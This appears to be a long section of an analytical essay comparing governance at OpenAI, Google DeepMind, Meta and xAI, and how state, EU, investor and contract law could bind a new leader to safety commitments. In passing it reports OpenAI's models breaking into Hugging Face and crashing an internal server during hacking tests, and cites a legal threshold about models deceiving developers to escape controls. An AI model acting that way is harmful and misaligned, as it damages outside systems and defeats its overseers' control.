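A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors, an arrangement that resembles Anthropic's trust. The other three labs have no similar body. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. How much a new leader could change at each lab depends on who appoints the leader, who can amend the safety framework, and who outside management can stop a release.

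### Who would choose OpenAI's next chief executive?

OpenAI began as a charity. In December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a separate company in which the charity would have no more power than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for the charity to have more power than that. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through special Class N shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, these shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, whom it can replace at any time.

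If Sam Altman left, the company's board would choose his successor. The OpenAI Foundation could dismiss the company's directors if they chose badly, but the two boards consist of nearly the same people. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July the Foundation announced two new directors for both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. In September Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the company's entire board.

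Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote there. If they wanted the Foundation to remove the company's directors for choosing a reckless chief executive, they would need six votes, a majority of the Foundation's board. At least four of those votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics including a former OpenAI employee, argues that the power to appoint and dismiss directors would mean little if most of them were loyal mainly to the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI defends shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Such directors do at least know the business they supervise, which makes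 them harder to mislead.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation has a financial stake in its company's growth. It held 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This money would pay for charitable work, so a director could see delaying a model as a loss to the charity.

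OpenAI's shareholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, and employees and other investors held 47%. With one vote per share, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would take about 90% of the other votes, which is impossible without Microsoft. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, it would take about 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors might hesitate to delay a profitable model if they expected to lose their seats for it.

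### Could OpenAI's safety committee stop a new chief executive?

OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases and on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The main outside check on the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board, chaired by Kolter. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If a new chief executive loosened those thresholds, the committee could still halt a model's release.

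Kolter has less personal power than his prominence suggests. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, described a committee of four whose other three members also sat on the company's board. Christiano has since joined the committee, and he and Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now a little evidence that it has. Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's first months under the new structure, reports that he described no resistance from the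 company. That is encouraging, but nobody has yet seen the committee face a chief executive who refuses to wait.

The committee can only act on what it knows. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff had connected suspicious activity to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these earlier warnings.

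Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and by September the Foundation had not appointed its own chief executive. The members of Kolter's committee are part-time directors who may have to rely on the managers they are supposed to supervise, whereas a central bank's rate-setters can ask their own economists to check a finance ministry's figures. A new chief executive at OpenAI could weaken the committee by giving it less information.

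In late September, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, with no public sign that the committee forced it to. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The delay is good evidence of how the present leadership behaves, but only weak evidence about how much a less careful successor could do without being stopped.

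The Preparedness Framework also leaves a successor wide discretion. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 the version in force was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. That version also set no specific safeguards for models at the "critical" level, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached it. The company then classed Astra as critical for cyberattacks and had to choose safeguards as it went along. A chief executive who took over before OpenAI finished its current rewrite could decide what the new version contained.

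OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the company faces penalties under California law only if it violates a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain points out that this document omits several of the Preparedness Framework's promises, including the one to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. Those would be among the easiest promises for a new leader to drop.

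### What did OpenAI promise the attorneys general?

OpenAI could not easily have restructured over the objections of both attorneys general, and they used this to obtain commitments. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is a signed memorandum. Delaware attached similar conditions to its decision not to object, as set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The terms that matter most for a change of leader are:

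| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | The Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not published what counts as a safety decision |
| Safety committee | It can halt releases, and its chair can't sit on the company's board | The terms don't stop the Foundation from appointing a more compliant chair |
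| Major changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The state gets time to object, but no automatic veto |
| Openness | The company reports publicly every year, and its senior managers are available to meet California's officials every quarter | OpenAI writes the report |

OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public benefit law. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would breach a duty. The rule does not cover choices that affect safety indirectly, such as lobbying against regulation.

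The memorandum also lists decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changes to the company's mission and sales of major assets. The list does not include changes to the Preparedness Framework. The safety committee has a separate contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. That right should cover a rewrite of the framework, but the contract is not public.

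California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. It binds OpenAI as an organisation, so it would still apply under a new chief executive. But California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so those officials change too. A later attorney general could agree to end the memorandum or pay less attention to it.

Disputes over California's terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so the state would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Delaware's attorney general can also act for the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues either state could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. That is a real threat to directors who neglect their duties, though the model could easily be released before a court case ended.

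Delaware's terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this condition about seven weeks early with Christiano's appointment. California's terms required at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, this means that someone who was on both boards in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and OpenAI has not announced that anyone did. California may well accept Christiano instead, and an outside expert on AI alignment is probably more useful than a banker who has given up a company seat. But the number of directors who sit on both boards has not fallen, and they still hold a majority on each.

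### What would a stock market listing change?

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, and that investors had shown less interest than it had hoped. OpenAI had cut the amount it wanted to raise before listing from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

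When a company has trouble raising money, investors can ask for more in return, which might include a say over its directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation must approve almost any new share that carries votes in board elections, so a listing can't remove the Foundation's control by accident. But nine of the eleven people who would decide whether to approve such shares are also responsible for raising the company's money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation and the safety committee will keep their rights after the listing. The public prospectus should show whether they will, as Anthropic's did for its trust.

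### Google DeepMind

Alphabet's management can replace the head of Google DeepMind without a shareholder vote. The lab has no outside trustees or charity to object.

Alphabet's board appoints the chief executive, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace the board because together they hold slightly more than half of the votes. Most of their shares carry ten votes each. Under the terms in Google's 2004 prospectus, such a share drops to one vote if its owner sells it, with exceptions such as transfers between the founders or to family trusts they control. It also drops to one vote when its owner dies, though a founder can leave his voting power to the other for nine months.

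Founder control at Alphabet will probably end with a death or a large sale of shares, because neither founder would lose votes by resigning from a job or a board seat. Other shareholders will then choose the board that appoints the person Google DeepMind's head reports to. For example, if each founder has 26% of the votes and one dies, the survivor will have about 34% once the dead founder's shares fall to a tenth of their voting power. Other shareholders will have most of the rest.

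Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The lab's managers can amend the framework, and did so twice in 2025. Under the February 2025 version, plans for dealing with dangerous models went to internal councils, some in the lab and one in the wider company, all made up of Google employees. Alphabet's directors could stop a release, but the framework did not require anyone to consult them.

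DeepMind's founders tried to get stronger protection. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board and, according to Time magazine, promised that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. Google has since dropped its own public pledge against AI weapons. The founders also spent years after the sale negotiating for a separate legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. A subsidiary's leaders can win promises from a buyer when they sell, but they lose most of their bargaining power after the sale.

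### Meta

Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of Meta's votes with less than 15% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If he resigned as chief executive, he would keep those votes. The board would appoint his successor, but he could replace any director who chose someone he disliked.

When Mark Zuckerberg sells one of his Meta shares that carry extra votes, it normally becomes an ordinary share with one vote. But Meta, then called Facebook, warned investors in its 2012 prospectus that if he still controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a person or organisation of his choice. An heir with no experience of AI could then decide who runs one of the largest AI companies. At Alphabet, the founders' extra votes generally lapse when they die.

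In 2016 Facebook proposed a rule that would have ended Zuckerberg's voting majority if he stopped leading the company. The rule was part of a plan to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth and keep control. Some shareholders sued over the new shares, and in 2017 Facebook abandoned the plan, including the rule.

Meta published its first framework for the most dangerous AI risks in February 2025. Meta's managers wrote it and can amend it, and senior leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to release. While Zuckerberg runs the company, nobody in its structure can overrule him on this. If he handed over the job but kept his shares, he would become the outside check on his successor. How well that protected Meta's safety commitments would depend on what he thought of them by then.

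Meta has let an outside body overrule it on content moderation. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can order the company to restore or remove individual posts, but it has no power over AI releases.

### xAI

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and was about to list its own shares four months later (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Musk holds a majority of SpaceX's votes, so he can choose its directors, who appoint the executives who control xAI. An independent director could object to a release, but Musk could replace that director.

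If Musk died, his shares would go to his heirs or to whoever his will names. The company's charter would determine whether any extra votes went with them, and a single clause can decide this, as the difference between Alphabet and Meta shows. The charter would also determine whether any extra votes passed to a buyer if he sold his shares. If he only resigned, he would keep his votes unless the charter tied them to his job.

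Musk started xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation but gave up that legal safeguard in May 2024, CNBC reported. In August 2025, xAI published a full safety framework and said it would name employees responsible for particular risks, but those employees work for the people whose decisions they may need to oppose. Half of xAI's twelve co-founders had left by February 2026, so fewer people remained with the standing to argue with Musk.

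### One person's opinion or a board's membership

The table compares the four labs under their own rules. Courts and regulators could also stop a release at any of them.

| Lab | Who appoints the next leader | Who can amend the safety framework | Who outside management can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The chief executive, though the board can reverse the decision | The Foundation's safety committee |
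| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | The lab's managers | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Meta's managers | Nobody, while Zuckerberg is chief executive |
| xAI | SpaceX's leadership, which Musk controls | The company's managers | Nobody, while Musk runs SpaceX |

Founder control can make policy very stable, because no investor or director can force a change, but the policy lasts only as long as the founder's view does. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that companies should release their AI models for anyone to download and modify. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released this way, partly because of safety. Many safety researchers would welcome that change, but he could reverse it just as easily.

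A founder's stated concern about safety also does not reliably predict what the founder will do. Musk registered xAI as a company in March 2023. Later that month, he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

At OpenAI, policy is more likely to change through appointments. The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the board fills its own seats. Of the eleven directors, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were on the board before the crisis of November 2023, and three joined between July and September 2026. Every director could be replaced without any change to the board's written powers.

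OpenAI's arrangement is probably safer than Meta's against a sudden change of mind. One person can't quietly replace a majority of OpenAI's board, and outsiders can see each new appointment and object to it. The arrangement is weaker against a slow change, because each new director may look reasonable on their own. At Meta, the most important appointment could be one that Zuckerberg has already made in his will, and nobody outside his family and advisers would know.

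## Can law or contract bind a successor where company rules cannot?

A law or a contract binds the company itself, so it still applies when the chief executive changes. Laws in California, New York and Illinois penalise a company that ignores its safety framework or misleads people about it, but they allow a new leader to weaken the framework openly. European Union law also covers safety frameworks and protects more of their content, because it requires companies to reduce serious risks whatever they have promised. A private contract can protect a particular safeguard if the other party wants to enforce it.

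### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

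SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside testers, but leaves the substance to management. A company could cover outside testing by promising it for every model, or by writing that it will consult outsiders when it sees a need. The duty to comply covers only the framework, so it would not protect a separate pledge such as OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power.

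The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same template from January 2027, but requires companies to describe their methods "in detail". Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can also make rules under the law, which could make it stricter over time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, but the duty to have a framework and the annual audits start only in January 2028.

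New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, and to renew it if ownership of a model changes hands. The states would therefore learn of a sale, but a company does not have to file again just because its chief executive changes.

The EU AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

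| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, for companies that sign the code |
| After a material change to the framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Code: send it to the EU's AI Office within five working days |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
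| Outside checks | Company must describe its approach | Company must describe its approach | Independent audit every year | Code: outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly for safety staff | None in this law | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
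| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The information on the Illinois fines comes from *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

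### A new chief executive drops a safeguard

Suppose a Californian company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a weapon. A new chief executive takes over in March 2027 and wants to release a model on 1 June without these tests, which would take six weeks.

The chief executive could try to change the framework. SB 53 doesn't specify who inside the company has to agree, so that depends on the company's own rules. At OpenAI the chief executive could decide, while at Anthropic the board would have to approve the change.

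If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that made the change on 20 May would have until 19 June, more than two weeks after the release. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could write that its rivals don't run such tests, provided this was true and was its real reason.

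The public would probably find out on 1 June anyway, because by the day of release the company must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 also doesn't make clear which version of the framework applies between the change and its publication. A court might decide that the company had to follow the old one until it published the new one, so a cautious lawyer would advise publishing first.

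The chief executive could instead leave the promise on the website and skip the tests. This would break the duty to comply with the framework, and the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. If the company also claimed in its report to have followed the framework, that would be a second violation, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

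Two violations would cost at most $2 million, which would hardly matter to a large lab. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 24 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The bad publicity and the risk of further investigation might matter more. SB 53 itself gives the attorney general no power to stop the release. California's general law against unlawful business practices might allow a court order to stop it, but this would be a new use of that law.

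### Does the law protect the promise or only honesty about it?

SB 53 protects the content of a promise only while the promise remains in the company's framework. Once the company has removed it and published a reason, the law requires the company to be honest about the new policy and comply with it. This still improves on a purely voluntary framework, which a new leader could quietly ignore. In terms of Jensen's model of delegation, SB 53 makes a promise somewhat harder to abandon, but much of the deterrent comes from how employees, customers and voters react to the announcement.

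The law may also discourage specific promises. A company that promises outside tests for every model can break the law by missing one, but it would be almost impossible to show that it had broken a promise to "consider" them. OpenAI's legally binding Frontier Governance Framework already omits several promises that the company makes in its Preparedness Framework. A careful successor might prefer to keep the legally binding document as short and vague as the law allows.

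*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach on the grounds that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and is meant to help governments check their claims. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, but its argument is good. A test that was useful in 2026 might be useless two years later, and a new leader should be free to replace it with a better one. Unfortunately, SB 53 also lets a leader replace the test just to save six weeks.

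Under European law, deleting the promise would not end the company's duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The European Commission could tell the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the European market. It has been able to fine companies since August 2026. For Anthropic, a fine of 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

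This protection has gaps too. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria, which a successor could loosen. A new leader could also withdraw from the code, though the AI Act would still apply. Or they could release the model only outside Europe.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is on public record yet, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. SB 53 did badly in its first major test, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

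The threshold for reporting is high. An incident generally has to cause death or injury, or at least $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, a company must report only if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

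State attorneys general have used their general investigative powers instead. In June 2026, before the break-in, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a separate subpoena over the break-in. California served its own at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

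Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI has since notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. Duball also described reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was likely to step up its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Governments often settle such cases if the company agrees to change its behaviour. Such a settlement would still bind OpenAI under its next chief executive, as would its existing terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

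### What investors can enforce

Investors gained a right to sue over Anthropic's safety promises when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. Under American law, a company is liable for an important false statement in the prospectus for its shares, even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. People who bought those shares can sue both the company and its directors, though the directors can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts carefully.

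Investors have a harder case over later statements, such as a chief executive's remarks to analysts. They must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it caused them to lose money. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue without proving that investors lost anything.

Securities law can make a leader personally responsible for misleading investors. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time, paid $1 million, and neither he nor Boeing admitted wrongdoing.

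But investor law also mainly requires a company to describe its safety policy honestly, rather than to keep it. If a prospectus accurately describes the policy, it does not become false when a new chief executive changes the policy a year later. The company would risk liability if it kept telling investors that it ran a test it had dropped. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague statements, such as a company saying it "takes safety seriously", because reasonable investors don't rely on such statements.

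Investors may not want to enforce a safety promise. If dropping a safety test brings in more revenue and nothing goes wrong, the share price may rise, and shareholders have no loss to recover. They usually sue after the broken promise has become public and the price has fallen, and by then the model may already have caused harm.

### Contracts with customers and governments

A contract can protect the content of a promise directly. A hospital group could agree to buy access to a model only if the developer has outsiders test each new version. The developer's next chief executive could not cancel that clause by editing the developer's framework, and a buyer of the developer would normally inherit it. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement lasted 25 years this way.

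Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The hospital group could sue, or stop paying if the contract allowed it, but a member of the public whom the model put at risk probably could not sue. Courts also tend to award money rather than order a company to keep its promise. The hospital group might also accept a discount in return for dropping the clause. McCallum's objection applies here too, because the two parties can agree to undo the arrangement whenever it suits them.

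A government has more reason than a hospital to think about the general public, but it may want fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to stop federal agencies from using the company's models. A successor who cared more about government revenue might well have agreed.

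California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A new chief executive could therefore escape part of the law by signing such a contract, without any vote in the state legislature.

### Outside evaluators and whistleblowers

The attorney general and the courts can act only if someone finds out that a company has broken its promise. Outside evaluators such as METR usually see a company's models and records at the company's invitation, which a new leader can withdraw. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would let an evaluator sue if the company denied it access, but an evaluator that hopes for more work from the company might hesitate to sue.

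From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

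The auditor mainly checks whether the company complies with the law, including its own framework. If a new chief executive had removed a safeguard from the framework, the auditor would have no broken promise to report. But the auditor must also assess whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its safety rules and given them enough power. This could expose a leader who kept the framework's text but sidelined the safety staff, a change that would easily go unnoticed under California's and New York's publication rules.

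The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Good auditors may also be scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California passed two laws in 2026 that set up a state-recognised system of independent AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), though SB 53 itself does not require an audit.

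Whistleblowers can reveal what an invited evaluator never sees. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and normally share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

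An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also issue a temporary order to protect the employee during the case.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law's whistleblower rules protect. An employee who moves from safety work to product development after a change of leader may therefore lose the special protection. California's general whistleblower law still covers that employee, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and openly dropping a safeguard can be dangerous without being illegal.

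New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois provides both whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53's special protection also doesn't cover employees who give information to outside evaluators. The three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had allegedly shared confidential information with evaluators. One of them told reporters they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, during reviews of the Hugging Face break-in. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

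### Federal proposals

Congress could replace all three state laws, and under SB 53's own terms federal law overrides it. The Trump administration has favoured a single national policy, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already asked whether it could override such laws itself. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed the idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or the courts set them aside.

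In late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a White House framework that includes stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg circulated an early version of it. The framework is not binding, so a new chief executive could abandon it without being penalized by a court. The framework would weaken existing protections if Congress accepted it as a reason to remove the state laws.

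The states have left some room for a stronger federal system. California and New York can let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois allows federal rules to replace its whole law, but only if they require equivalent audits.

A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would do more to protect the content of safety policy. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing their most advanced models, and would fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day. A new chief executive could not avoid the tests by rewriting the company's framework. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

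## Which central bank lessons fail for private AI companies?

The law leaves much to a company's own rules, including who can drop a safeguard and who can dismiss staff who object. Research on central banks suggests making such rules hard to change and giving the people who enforce them secure jobs. But a central bank is a public body with a measurable goal and no competitor issuing the same currency, so some of this advice needs changing for an AI company. Giving the wrong person a secure job could make matters worse.

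### Do the owners gain from a binding promise?

Only the legislature can change the law that sets a central bank's purpose, but a company's owners can rewrite the charter that sets its purpose if enough of them agree. OpenAI has agreed to notify California before making such a change, but few companies have an agreement like that.

Owners may also have less reason than a government to want a binding promise. In the earlier inflation example, a binding promise benefited the government by cutting its own loss from 4 to 2. Now suppose that delaying an AI model would cost its developer 10 and prevent expected harm of 30, of which 5 would fall on the developer. The other 25 would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. Society would gain 20 from the delay, but the owners would lose 5. They would prefer to release the model both before and after promising a delay, so the problem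 isn't time inconsistency, and they have no reason to bind themselves. Only a law or the threat of damages would make the delay worthwhile for them.

The answer changes if a believable promise also attracts careful staff and loyal customers. If those are worth 8, the owners end up 3 ahead by binding themselves. They then face the central bank's problem of keeping a promise after they have already benefited from it. Anthropic may have started in this position. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and some prominent people in that community have openly broken with it. If such recruits matter less to its success, its owners gain less from the promise. The case for binding rules therefore applies to private AI companies only where owners benefit from being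 believed.

### What could outsiders measure?

Most rich countries publish an inflation figure every month, and bond prices give a daily measure of the inflation investors expect. If ordinary ten-year government bonds yield 4.3% and bonds whose payments rise with prices yield 2%, investors expect inflation to average roughly 2.3%, though the gap also reflects risk. Economists can check whether the gap widens on the day a government names a new central bank governor.

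Nobody has an agreed index of AI safety, even for narrow questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out that the industry has no common way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easy the technique is to obtain. The scale would help companies decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it wouldn't show whether a lab tests its models less carefully than it did a year ago.

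Outsiders can't judge a lab by counting disasters either, because disasters are rare. Suppose a careful lab has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. The careful lab would have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the careless lab about 66%. If outsiders began by thinking a lab equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe would raise their estimate that it was careful from 50% to only 55%. A new central bank governor could earn far more trust than that in three years.

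A track record is therefore a poor source of credibility for a lab trying to prevent rare disasters, although it is one of the best for a central bank. Share prices can't replace it. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and then fell closer to $1 trillion, but nobody can tell from this whether investors thought its safety work had changed.

AI companies could use only a weaker form of Walsh's idea of linking a leader's pay to results, by tying pay to safety work that an auditor can check. A chief executive could still meet every target by running hurried tests that find nothing.

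### The cost of waiting when rivals don't

Competition tends to punish a central bank for breaking its promise, because people can move their savings from a badly managed currency into dollars, though they do this mostly when inflation is high. AI companies, however, often lose ground to competitors by keeping their safety promises. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. A lab that falls behind may also lose researchers who want to work on the best models, and investors who expect it to lead.

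Competition can make delaying a dangerous model pointless, even for a leader who cares about everyone's welfare. Suppose a delay gives up 3 units of benefit and prevents 10 units of harm, unless a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. If the chance of that is p, the delay prevents expected harm of 10(1 − p), which is more than 3 only if p is below 0.7. A leader who cared twice as much about harm would delay if p was below 0.85. But if the rival was certain to go ahead, no amount of concern would make the delay worthwhile. Rogoff's remedy of appointing a more conservative leader therefore becomes less effective as rivals catch up.

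This example assumes that a second dangerous model adds no harm, which is probably too generous to the lab. The second model may enable more attackers or have weaker safeguards than the first. A lab that wants to release its model also has a reason to overestimate p.

The central bank lesson fails for a lab acting alone but works better for rules that bind every lab, because those reduce the chance that a rival goes ahead. Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Its spokesperson also told Nolan that it wants companies to compete on safety. That would help only if customers could tell which lab was safer, and they have no index for comparing them.

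### Can the next leader repair the damage?

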